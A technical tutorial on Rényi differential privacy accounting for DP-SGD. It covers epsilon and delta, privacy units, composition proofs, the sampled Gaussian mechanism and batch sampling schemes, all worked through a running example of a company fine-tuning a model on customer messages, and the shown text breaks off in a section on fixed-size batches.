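# Rényi privacy accounting for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, and how the choice of epsilon affects model utility

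## Background: training with noisy gradients, and what epsilon and delta promise

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a neural network on personal data while limiting how much anyone can learn from the finished network about any one item in that data. Ordinary training takes thousands of steps, each using the gradient from a small batch of examples to adjust the network's parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on that batch. DP-SGD limits each example's contribution to the gradient to a fixed maximum length, then adds random noise to the total. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave the method its standard form and introduced a procedure, called a privacy accountant, for calculating how much protection the noise provides over a whole training run. The accountant expresses this protection as two numbers, ε (epsilon)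 and δ (delta). Smaller values mean more privacy but require more noise, which usually makes the model worse.

Suppose a company has 50,000 private messages from its customers and wants a program that drafts replies. It fine-tunes a language model already trained on public text, which means it continues the training on the messages. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next word of its training text, so a name or account number that occurs in a single message can become the most likely continuation of the words before it. Anyone who can guess those words can then recover the name or number by typing them into the model.

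A fine-tuned model can memorize private text that appears only in its inputs. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital records for tasks such as writing a follow-up plan, where patients' names appeared only in the input. The tuned model gave those names a much higher probability than the original model did. Deleting repeated text may not be enough to prevent this. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists repetition among the strongest influences on what a model reproduces, but in the hospital data the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often an attack extracted it. A company that wants to protect every message, including the ones that look harmless, needs a guarantee that does not depend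 on guessing which text is at risk.

### Neighbouring datasets, ε and δ

Differential privacy provides its guarantee by comparing a training run on the real data with one on a neighbouring dataset that differs by one unit of data. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023), a guide for practitioners, distinguishes three ways the datasets can differ. Under add-or-remove, the neighbour has one record more or one fewer. Under zero-out, a blank replaces one record, which keeps the dataset size fixed and avoids some technical difficulties in the analysis. Under replace-one, the replacement can be any other record.

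Replacement is the most demanding rule. If every record is a number between −1 and 1 and the computation is a sum, adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. At the same ε, a replace-one guarantee is therefore about twice as strong as the other two, so published values of ε can be compared only if the teams used comparable rules.

A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

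Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness of training, chiefly the added noise. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. Adding a message to the company's data or removing one therefore changes the probability of any set of training outcomes by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus δ.

The additive δ is an allowance for the ε bound to fail. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, a procedure emits, with probability δ for each record, an output that could not occur without that record. It would expose δn of n records on average. For the company's 50,000 messages, that is half a message at δ = 10⁻⁵ and a twentieth of one at δ = 10⁻⁶. This is why the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. One convention they suggest, δ = 1/n^1.1, gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶ for 50,000 messages, which is still about a third of 1/n. The Gaussian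 noise that DP-SGD uses does not fail so completely, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when the ε bound breaks.

### One message or one customer

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a unit, and the guarantee depends on that choice. If the company's unit is a message, neighbouring datasets differ in one message. A customer who sent 200 messages gets a guarantee about each one separately, while the other 199 stay in the data and may repeat the same address or illness. If the unit is a customer, the neighbouring dataset omits everything that customer wrote.

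In real datasets, some people contribute far more records than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang et al., 2024) uses 240,173 training records from a public archive of emails from Enron, a bankrupt company. The median sender had 2 records and the mean was 13.2, but one sender had 5,049. Record-level privacy protects that sender far less than the median sender.

Group privacy converts the weaker record-level promise into the stronger user-level one. If each user contributes at most k records, a record-level ε becomes a user-level kε, and δ grows much faster. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, a cap of 20 records turns ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ into ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Tighter conversions exist for DP-SGD, and Chua and colleagues used one. McMahan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, judged the generic conversion impractical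 for their setting and built user-level protection into the training. The version that Chua and colleagues tested draws a batch of users, averages the gradient over a few records from each, and clips that average, so that a user with many records can influence a step no more than any other user can.

For text, the meaning of "one record" depends on how the data is prepared. Training software splits text into sequences of a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and by default DP-SGD protects each sequence as one record. The sequence length, normally chosen for computing efficiency, therefore becomes part of the privacy guarantee. *How to DP-fy ML* warns that 32-token and 128-token sequences give substantially different protection at the same (ε, δ). *VaultGemma* (Google, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its data preparation could pack several short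 documents into one sequence or split a long document across several, and two copies of the same sequence counted as separate records.

User-level protection also has a gap. Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that a whole community can share a secret. If six relatives write to the company about one person's diagnosis, withholding any one relative's messages leaves the diagnosis in the data. User-level differential privacy can protect the diagnosis only as well as withholding those messages would.

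### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose the company's privacy unit is one message. The people training the model choose an expected batch size B, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ. With B = 500 and σ = 4, each step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch by including each of the 50,000 messages independently with probability q = B/n = 0.01. This is Poisson sampling, which the standard accounting assumes. The batch averages 500 messages, and its size varies by about 22 either way.
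2. Compute a separate gradient for every message in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the total, so software often has no quick way to do this, and it is usually the slowest part of the method.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds C, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC, independently, to every coordinate of the sum.
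6. Divide by the expected batch size, 500, whatever size the batch turned out to have.
7. Move the parameters a short distance against the resulting noisy average.

Clipping must come before summing. Once every message's gradient has length at most C, adding or removing one message moves the sum by at most C, and noise in proportion to C can hide a shift of that size. Clipping the averaged gradient, as many people do to keep ordinary training stable, does not limit how much one message contributes to the average. After step 5, processing the noisy sum cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the messages again, so the company can feed the result to a more elaborate optimiser without losing any privacy.

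Once δ is set, the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps determine ε. The clipping norm C does not affect ε, because the noise scales with C. It still affects the model, since a very low value distorts the gradients and a high one adds more noise than necessary.

Step 6 divides the noise by the batch size, so the noise-to-batch ratio, σ/B, measures the noise on the average gradient. Here it is 4/500 = 0.008, in units of C. Every coordinate gets noise of this size, so if the company is training a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.008 × √1,000,000 = 8 times C, while the average of the clipped gradients cannot be much longer than C. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at every step and largely cancels, while the signal accumulates. Larger batches lower the ratio. VaultGemma used a noise multiplier of 0.614 with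 an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, for a ratio of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Epsilon as odds

Damien Desfontaines's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates ε with an old survey technique. In a poll on illegal drug use, each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. Drug users therefore say yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25% of the time. A yes is three times as likely from a user, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Someone who thought a neighbour was 50% likely to take drugs would raise that estimate to 75% after hearing the neighbour say yes.

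Suppose an observer knows the whole training dataset except whether it contains a particular message. By Bayes' rule, after the observer sees the result of training, their odds that the message was included equal their prior odds times the ratio of the result's probabilities with and without the message. When δ = 0, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so the odds can grow by at most that factor.

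| ε | e^ε | Belief of 50% rises to at most | Belief of 1% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | about 2,980 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer can learn almost nothing. At ε = 2 a 50% guess can become fairly confident, but a guess that started out unlikely stays unlikely. At ε = 8 the guarantee alone barely limits what the observer can learn. Ponomareva and colleagues still place values up to 10 in a tier they call reasonable, partly because organisations have adopted such values and partly because real attackers usually know far less than this observer and want something harder to get, such as the text of a message. The table can neither support nor refute this argument about real attacks.

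*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) collects earlier proofs that pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, bounds how far such a well-informed observer's odds can move. When δ is positive, one of the proven results bounds the distance between what the observer believes after the release and what they would have believed had the person's data been absent. Neither guarantee prevents inferences from general patterns. If the tuned model reveals that most of the company's customers complain about late deliveries, an outsider can infer that a given customer probably did too, and could infer it just as well if that customer had never written.

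### Privacy loss, and the trouble with adding it up

The ratio that ε caps is a property of each possible result, and most results come nowhere near the cap. The privacy loss of a result o is the logarithm of that ratio,

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, interprets the privacy loss as evidence about which dataset was used. A loss above zero is evidence for D, a loss below zero is evidence for D′, and a larger magnitude means stronger evidence. The loss is random because training is random. Pure ε-differential privacy requires that the loss never exceed ε. If the loss stays at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

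With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is normally distributed. Suppose the observer of one DP-SGD step knows that the message, if it exists, is in the batch. With σ = 4 and a gradient at the full clipping length, the loss has mean 1/(2σ²), about 0.03, and standard deviation 1/σ, or 0.25. It is usually small and often negative, in which case the noise misleads the observer. It exceeds 1 about five times in 100,000.

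Every step loses some privacy because it releases a new noisy gradient computed from the data. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the observer sees all the noisy gradients, not just the final model, and someone who sees many noisy gradients from the same data can average out some of the noise. Since the noise in different steps is independent, the probability ratios multiply and the privacy losses add.

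By the basic composition theorem, the ε and δ of a combination of procedures are at most the sums of their individual values. In the company's run, a single step has an ε of about 0.022 at a δ of 10⁻⁹, allowing for the 1% chance that a given message is in the batch. Over 10,000 steps, these add up to ε ≈ 220 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This bound is valid but useless, since e^220 has 96 digits.

The sum is so large because it adds up the worst-case loss at every step. Steinke gives an example with k noisy releases where the combined loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. A message that enters 100 of the company's batches has a total loss with mean about 3.1 and standard deviation 2.5, even if the observer knows which batches. A loss of 1 at every one of those steps would total 100, nearly 39 standard deviations above the mean.

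A better method therefore bounds how large the total loss can plausibly get and lets δ cover the rest. The strong composition theorem does this for private mechanisms in general, with an ε that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues did it for Gaussian noise with sampled batches by tracking the moments of the privacy loss, which later became the basis for Rényi differential privacy. They compared the two methods on these same settings: a sampling rate of 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. Strong composition gave ε ≈ 9.34 and their accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. An observer who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data could become 99.99% sure under the first bound and 78% sure under the second, although the noise, the batches and the finished model are the same.

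## Proof: how Rényi divergence adds up the privacy loss of many steps

Abadi and colleagues reached the smaller of those two bounds by recording more about each step than a single pair (ε, δ). Their method, the moments accountant, measures the privacy loss on a scale that exaggerates large values. For a step with privacy loss L and a positive number λ, it uses

K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)],

where E is the average over the randomness of the step and K takes the largest value that any pair of neighbouring datasets produces. At λ = 1 a loss of 5 counts about 148 times as much as a loss of 0, and the ratio grows with λ. Two properties make K useful. The values for successive steps add up, and a bound on the total limits how often the total loss is large, because Markov's inequality puts the probability of a loss above ε at no more than e^(K(λ) − λε).

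*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) turned this accounting method into a privacy definition. The definition uses Alfréd Rényi's 1961 measure of the difference between two distributions.

### Rényi divergence and RDP

For two distributions P and Q and an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

A training procedure M satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy, or RDP, if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρ for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions. Here ρ bounds the procedure's privacy loss at order α. The moments accountant tracks the same quantity in other units, and *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2018) gives the conversion α = λ + 1 and ρ = K(λ)/λ.

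The order α determines how much weight the divergence gives to rare, revealing outcomes, and the divergence never falls as α rises. In the coin-flip survey on drug use, the divergence between the users' answers and everyone else's approaches 0.55, the average privacy loss, as α falls to 1. It is 0.85 at order 2 and 1.07 at order 10. As α grows without limit, it approaches ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the largest possible loss and the ε of pure differential privacy.

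Gaussian noise has no finite maximum privacy loss, because a sufficiently extreme noise value can make the output more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour by any factor. The Rényi divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is still finite at every finite order. RDP can therefore describe DP-SGD with a curve that gives the privacy loss at each order, while pure differential privacy, which needs a finite maximum loss, cannot describe it.

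### Why the costs of successive steps add

In DP-SGD, the noisy gradient from the first step changes the network, and the changed network determines the gradient each message produces in the second step. Steinke points out that the privacy losses of such steps are not independent, so a proof cannot simply multiply their averages. It can instead use the weaker fact that the second step obeys its own bound whatever the first step produced.

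Mironov's proof for two steps goes as follows. Let x be the output of the first step and y the output of the second. On dataset D the pair has probability P₁(x)·P₂(y given x), and on D′ it has probability Q₁(x)·Q₂(y given x). The ratio of the two, raised to the power α, splits into a factor for each step:

(P₁(x)/Q₁(x))^α · (P₂(y given x)/Q₂(y given x))^α.

For fixed x, the average of the second factor over y is at most e^((α−1)ρ₂) if the second step has Rényi divergence at most ρ₂ at order α for every possible x. The average of the first factor over x is at most e^((α−1)ρ₁), where ρ₁ bounds the first step's divergence at the same order. The average of the product is therefore at most e^((α−1)(ρ₁+ρ₂)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 shows that the divergence of the two steps together is at most ρ₁ + ρ₂.

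The split works only if both ratios are raised to the same power. Rényi divergence bounds therefore add at a fixed order, and an accountant keeps a separate running total for each order it tracks. The bound for T identical steps is T times the bound for one step, and bounds for steps with different amounts of noise or different batch sizes add in the same way.

Privacy loss is much harder to add up with (ε, δ) pairs. A single Gaussian step satisfies a range of pairs, and picking one throws away information about the others. Each use of the strong composition theorem adds another choice of pairs, so the possibilities multiply as the steps accumulate. Mironov also cites a proof that finding the best combined guarantee for steps with different (ε, δ) values is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

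### The cost of Gaussian noise without sampling

Consider first a step in which the extra message always takes part, so that the privacy loss is normal with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. The logarithm of the average of e^(λL) is then λ times the mean plus λ²/2 times the variance, so

K(λ) = λ/(2σ²) + λ²/(2σ²).

Dividing by λ and writing α for λ + 1 gives the Rényi divergence of one step, α/(2σ²), which is proportional to the order α. T steps have a total divergence of Tα/(2σ²), the same as a single step with noise multiplier σ/√T. A thousand steps at σ = 1 therefore reveal as much as one step at σ ≈ 0.03.

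### From RDP back to epsilon and delta

Organisations state their guarantees as (ε, δ), so the accountant has to convert its totals at the end. If one step costs ρ at order α, Mironov's original rule gives

ε = Tρ + ln(1/δ)/(α−1).

This is the Markov bound from the moments accountant, solved for ε. The second term comes from converting a bound on an average into a bound on the tail, and it shrinks as the order rises.

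Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, found a smaller value for the same cost:

ε = Tρ + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α−1).

Their proof treats the observer as running a statistical test that uses the output to guess whether the dataset was D or D′. Let u be the probability of guessing D when the dataset was D, and v the probability of guessing D when it was D′. A good test has a high u and a low v. On a plot of u against v, (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires every test to lie on or below the straight line u = e^ε·v + δ, which has slope e^ε and height δ at v = 0. A total Rényi divergence of at most R at order α instead gives the bound u ≤ (e^R·v)^((α−1)/α), whose boundary is a curve. Any straight line of the first form that stays on or above this curve gives a valid (ε, δ) guarantee.

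Mironov's line lies above the curve without touching it, while Balle and colleagues used the line that just touches it. At order 8 this lowers ε by 0.43, regardless of the noise, the number of steps or δ. The curve also shows that RDP rules out the worst failure that δ permits, an output that proves a particular message was in the data. If an outcome cannot occur on D′, then v = 0, so u must be 0 as well.

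*Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best general conversion rule using only the RDP costs is to find the region of error rates that each order allows and take the intersection of these regions. Exact numerical accountants avoid the loss in conversion by keeping the whole distribution of the privacy loss. However, *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) finds settings with fixed-size batches in which a Rényi accountant gives the smaller ε.

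### Choosing the order

The guarantee holds at every order at once, so the analyst can compute ε at many orders and report the smallest. This does not weaken privacy, because the calculation does not use the data. At order 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵, the second term of the original rule alone is 11.5. At very high orders that term nearly vanishes, but the accumulated privacy loss Tρ is large. The best order lies somewhere between, and Wang and colleagues showed that ε under the original rule has only one local minimum as the order varies, so a simple search finds it.

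The accountant of Abadi and colleagues checked a fixed list of λ values, and they found λ up to 32 sufficient for their settings. If the list omits the best order, the resulting ε is still valid but larger than necessary.

Suppose the company wants a better model than it got from 10,000 steps at σ = 4, and plans 1,000 steps at σ = 1, with δ still at 10⁻⁵. If every message took part in every step, the total Rényi divergence at order α would be 500α, and the original rule would give ε = 500α + 11.5/(α−1). This is smallest at an order of about 1.15, where ε is roughly 650. The tighter rule lowers it by only about 3. Most of the 650 reflects real privacy loss, which has mean 500 and standard deviation 32 and exceeds 635 in one run out of 100,000, so noise at this level cannot protect a message that takes part in every step.

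### The cost of a Poisson-sampled step

When the company samples its batches, the observer does not know which batches contain a given message. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, calculated how much this uncertainty reduces the privacy loss. Let D′ be D with one extra message. If we measure lengths in units of the clipping norm, the extra message moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most 1.

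The proof first fixes the set T of other messages in the batch. On D, the step releases the sum of the gradients in T plus Gaussian noise. On D′, it does the same with probability 1 − q, and with probability q the sum also includes the extra message's gradient. Poisson sampling includes each message independently of the others, so each set T is as likely on D as on D′. The two output distributions are therefore mixtures over T with the same weights, and the Rényi divergence between them is at most the largest divergence between matching components. This means it is enough to bound the divergence for the worst possible T. The resulting bound holds even if an observer knows which other messages are in the batch and is uncertain only about whether the extra one is present.

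With T fixed, the sum of its gradients shifts both distributions equally and drops out. The only remaining difference is a possible shift of length at most 1 in one direction. The noise is the same in every direction, so we can rotate the coordinates until the shift lies along the first axis. The other coordinates then have the same distribution on both datasets and add nothing to the divergence. The privacy loss therefore does not depend on the number of parameters in the network, even though the noise vector grows with it.

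Finally, a shift shorter than 1 is never worse than a full one. Anyone holding the output for a shift of 1 could rescale it and add more noise to obtain the output for a shorter shift, and processing an output cannot increase the divergence. The whole problem has now come down to two distributions on a line:

- without the message, N(0, σ²);
- with the message in the dataset, (1−q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²).

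Write μ₀ for the density of the first and μ for the density of the second. The definition of RDP covers both directions, so there are two averages to control:

A_α = E[(μ(z)/μ₀(z))^α], with z drawn from μ₀,

B_α = E[(μ₀(z)/μ(z))^α], with z drawn from μ.

The privacy loss of one step is the logarithm of the larger of A_α and B_α, divided by α − 1. A_α is manageable to compute, but the same method does not work easily for B_α because its denominator is a sum of two densities. Abadi and colleagues computed both by numerical integration and took the maximum. Mironov and colleagues proved that A_α ≥ B_α at every order, so computing A_α is enough. They paired each point z with its mirror image 1 − z, a map that swaps N(0, σ²) with N(1, σ²), and showed that every pair contributes at least as much to A_α as to B_α.

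The inequality also makes sense because a single step can give stronger evidence for the message's presence than for its absence. Since μ is never smaller than (1−q)·μ₀, the privacy loss in favour of absence is at most ln(1/(1−q)), which is about 0.01 for the company. The privacy loss in favour of presence has no upper limit, because a very large z is far more likely if the message was in the batch.

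### The formula for whole-number orders

With N(1, σ²) written as μ₁, the ratio μ/μ₀ is (1−q) + q·μ₁/μ₀. If α is a whole number, the binomial theorem expands its α-th power into α + 1 terms. The term with index k contains (μ₁/μ₀)^k, and completing the square in the exponent shows that the average of this under μ₀ is exp((k²−k)/(2σ²)). Therefore

A_α = Σ C(α,k) · (1−q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp((k²−k)/(2σ²)), summed over k from 0 to α,

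where C(α,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. The cost of the step at order α is ln(A_α)/(α−1).

The weights in front of the exponentials are familiar. They are the probabilities of getting k heads in α tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The exponential equals 1 for both k = 0 and k = 1, so only two or more heads add anything to the cost, and with a small q the probability of that is close to α(α−1)q²/2. At moderate orders the cost is then approximately

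αq²·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2.

The privacy loss of a step therefore scales roughly with the square of the sampling rate. At σ = 1, order 2 and q = 0.01, a step has a Rényi divergence of 0.00017, compared with 1 for a step that uses every message, which is a reduction by a factor of about 5,800.

For the company's original run, at σ = 4, the total Rényi divergence at order 20 is 0.65. The original conversion adds 0.61, giving ε ≈ 1.26, which matches the value Abadi and colleagues obtained from their accountant. The tighter conversion gives ε ≈ 1.04 for the same run, with a best order of 17.

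### Fractional orders and the closed-form bound

For a fractional α, the binomial expansion has infinitely many terms and converges only in powers of the smaller of (1−q)·μ₀ and q·μ₁ divided by the larger. Mironov and colleagues therefore split the real line where the two are equal, at z = 1/2 + σ²·ln(1/q − 1), and use a separate series on each side, adding terms until the sums settle. Rounding a fractional order up to the next whole number is cruder but safe, because the divergence never falls as the order rises. Fractional orders matter most when the best order is close to 1, as in the run that uses every message in every step.

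They also proved a bound that needs no summation. The cost of a sampled step is at most

2αq²/σ²,

provided that q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4 and the order is not too high. With L = ln(1 + 1/(q(α−1))), the limits on the order are

α ≤ σ²L/2 − 2 ln σ,

α ≤ (σ²L²/2 − ln 5 − 2 ln σ)/(L + ln(qα) + 1/(2σ²)).

The earlier formula from Abadi and colleagues had a remainder term of unspecified size, so it showed how the privacy loss scales but could not be used to guarantee a specific value. The new bound can, but it is loose. At σ = 4 and q = 0.01, it applies up to order 14 and is nearly four times the exact Rényi divergence at order 10. It gives ε ≈ 2.5 for the company's original run, twice the value from the sum. It does not apply to the new run because σ = 1 is below its minimum.

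Practitioners are better off using the sum, which a computer evaluates instantly. The closed form is still useful for showing how ε responds to the settings. When the cost is proportional to αq²/σ², minimising over the order gives an ε roughly proportional to

q·√(T·ln(1/δ))/σ.

Doubling the noise multiplier halves ε, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles it. In Abadi and colleagues' figures, extending the σ = 4 run from 100 passes over the data to 400 raised ε from 1.26 to 2.55, close to the expected doubling. Strong composition gave ε = 24.22 for the longer run. In their asymptotic analysis, strong composition requires about √ln(T/δ) times as much noise for the same ε.

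### What a proof assistant has checked

A small mistake in any of several steps of the derivation would invalidate the guarantee, so machine-checked proofs are valuable. In *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, Sato (2026) proved the composition theorem, the formula for the Gaussian mechanism's Rényi divergence and both conversions in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Sato also verified a third conversion, which takes the smaller of Balle and colleagues' formula and another expression. For the company's new run, it gives the same ε as Balle and colleagues' formula.

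For the sampled step, Sato verified only a looser bound, in which the privacy loss is proportional to q instead of q². That bound gives 0.017 per step for the two distributions above at order 2, with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, which is about 100 times the exact privacy loss. The sum over k therefore still depends on the pencil-and-paper proof by Mironov and colleagues.

Sato also gives what looks like a counterexample to the standard sampled bound, for a dataset of at most one record. The algorithm that Sato analyses adds noise separately for each sampled record, so an empty batch produces a fixed output with no noise. Any other output reveals that the record was in the dataset, which makes the divergence infinite. The counterexample does not apply to DP-SGD as Abadi and colleagues define it, because DP-SGD adds noise once per step even if the batch is empty. The same failure would occur, however,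 in software that skipped the noise for empty batches. The company's batches, which average 500 messages, would practically never be empty, but empty batches could easily occur with a small dataset and a low sampling rate.

### The running example at σ = 1

The table applies the formula to the company's new run, with q = 0.01, σ = 1, 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Order α | Cost of 1,000 steps | ε, original conversion | ε, tighter conversion |
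|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 11.68 | 10.30 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 4.20 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 2.89 | 2.35 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 2.63 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 2.54 | 2.11 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 3.22 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 38 | 40 | 39 |

At order 8, for instance, A_α is 1.006275. Its logarithm divided by 7 is 0.000894, which adds up to 0.89 over 1,000 steps. The original conversion adds 11.51/7 = 1.64, for a total ε of 2.54. The tighter conversion subtracts 0.13 and adds 1.35, for a total of 2.11. Order 8 gives the smallest ε of any whole-number order under both conversions, and fractional orders near it would lower the 2.54 by less than 0.1.

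With the same noise on every step, sampling lowers ε from about 650 to 2.11. The low orders also describe the typical case. The average privacy loss for the whole run is at most the Rényi divergence at order 2, which is 0.17. A loss of that size raises an observer's confidence that the message was in the data from 50% to 54%, while ε = 2.11 allows for a rise to 89% in unlucky runs.

### Why the cost jumps after order 8

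Up to order 8 the cost rises gently, by about 0.1 or 0.2 per order. It then doubles at order 9 and rises more than twentyfold at order 10. The cause is the last term of the sum, the one with k = α:

q^α · exp((α²−α)/(2σ²)).

The first factor shrinks by the same proportion with each additional order, but the second has α² in its exponent and eventually grows faster than the first shrinks. Going from order α to α + 1 multiplies the last term by q·e^(α/σ²). At σ = 1 and q = 0.01, this multiplier is 30 from order 8 to order 9 and 81 from order 9 to order 10. The term is 0.00014 at order 8, 0.0043 at order 9 and 0.35 at order 10, and its share of A_α − 1 rises from 2% to 30% to 85%. The share of the two-heads term, k = 2, falls from 72% at order 8 to less than 2% at order 10.

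Completing the square also shows which outcomes are responsible, because the term with index k becomes an average over outputs centred on z = k. The last term at order 10 therefore comes from outputs near 10, which lie ten standard deviations from the centre of the noise. A thousand training steps will practically never produce such an output, but the divergence at order 10 still counts them heavily because it raises the ratio μ/μ₀, which is enormous there, to the tenth power. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the company can ignore these outcomes, and choosing order 8 does so.

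Wang and colleagues described the same behaviour as a phase transition, for any noise distribution and for batches of a fixed size. Below a critical order, the Rényi divergence of a sampled step is proportional to the square of the sampling rate. Above it, with Gaussian noise, the divergence quickly approaches that of a step without sampling. They place the transition where the sampling rate, times the order, times e raised to the unsampled divergence, is about 1. For the company's settings this gives an order of about 5.7, somewhat lower than the order at which the jump appears in the table. With noise whose privacy loss is bounded, such as Laplace noise, the divergence instead levels off at high orders, at a value that sampling still reduces.

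The jump explains why accountants work with separate orders. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, an earlier definition, bounds the Rényi divergence at all orders with one straight line. For a sampled Gaussian step, that line has to be as steep as the one without sampling, α/(2σ²), or the divergence at high orders will exceed it. Rényi differential privacy bounds each order separately, so the accountant can use the low orders and ignore the rest.

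It also limits how much higher orders can help at small δ. If the company asks for δ = 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁵, higher orders would normally become more useful because they reduce the amount that a small δ adds to ε. But the Rényi divergence at order 9 is already too large, so the best whole-number order is still 8, and ε under the tighter conversion rises from 2.11 to 3.75.

More noise moves the jump to higher orders. The last term reaches 1 at an order of 1 + 2σ²·ln(1/q). With q = 0.01, that order is about 148 at σ = 4, 38 at σ = 2, 10 at σ = 1 and 3.3 at σ = 0.5. In the σ = 4 run, the best order was about 20, well below the jump, and ε followed the square-root rule. At lower noise, the jump cuts off the orders that the conversion needs. With 1,000 steps, the same q, the original conversion and the best whole-number order, halving σ from 2 to 1 roughly triples ε, from 0.86 to 2.54, and halving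 σ again multiplies ε by nearly seven, to about 17.

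## Proof: why the analysis assumes Poisson sampling, and what other ways of drawing batches change

Every ε calculated for the company so far depends on Poisson sampling, the first part of its recipe. At each training step, each of the 50,000 messages enters the batch with probability 0.01, independently of the other messages and the other steps. Most training programs instead shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size and work through them in order. Even when a shuffled run and a Poisson-sampled run use the same noise and produce equally good models, the ε of the shuffled run can be several times larger.

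### Independence between records and between steps

Under Poisson sampling, one message's presence does not affect which other messages enter the batch. The mixture derivation for the sampled step relied on this independence to fix the rest of the batch and subtract its gradients.

Poisson sampling also draws each batch independently. A message has a 1% chance of entering the second batch whether or not it was in the first. Each step's privacy bound therefore holds regardless of what earlier steps released, as composition requires.

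Now suppose the company shuffles its messages into 100 batches of 500, so that each message appears exactly once in a pass over the data, or epoch. A message that has not appeared in the first 99 batches must be in the last one. The earlier outputs may have convinced an observer that the message has yet to appear, in which case sampling gives it no protection in the last step. A proof for shuffling therefore can't add up worst cases step by step and has to treat the epoch as a whole.

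The main alternatives differ in which kind of independence they give up.

| How the batches form | Do records enter independently of each other? | Does each step draw afresh? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | yes | yes |
| Fixed-size batches, redrawn at every step | no | yes |
| Shuffling into equal batches | no | no |
| Balls-and-bins: each record picks one batch per epoch at random | yes | no |
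| Balanced sampling: each record picks exactly k of the T steps at random | yes | no |

Even with a fresh draw for every batch, an accountant can give a wrong result. Many exact accountants find the pair of neighbouring datasets that is worst for one step and compose that pair with itself. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr et al., 2025) shows with a small example that this pair may not be the worst over several steps. A program reports whether a batch contains a certain record, and its answer is correct with probability 3/4. The record enters each batch with probability 1/2. An accountant can compute δ in two directions, by measuring how much more likely outcomes are with the record than without it, or the reverse. For one run, the first direction always gives the larger δ. For two runs, the first is still larger at e^ε =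 2, where the values are 1/8 and 1/16, but the second is larger at e^ε = 4/3, where they are 1/6 and 11/48. An accountant that computed only one direction would report too small a δ at some values of ε.

The remedy is to compute both directions and keep the larger value, as Google's accounting library does. Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for Gaussian noise without finding such a flip, and conjecture that none exists. Rényi accounting does not depend on this conjecture, because Mironov and colleagues proved which direction is worse at every order, and the Rényi bounds for the steps add at each order.

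### Fixed-size batches double the shift

Suppose the company draws a fresh batch of exactly 500 messages at every step. The steps are independent, so their privacy losses still compose, but a message that enters the batch now takes the place of another.

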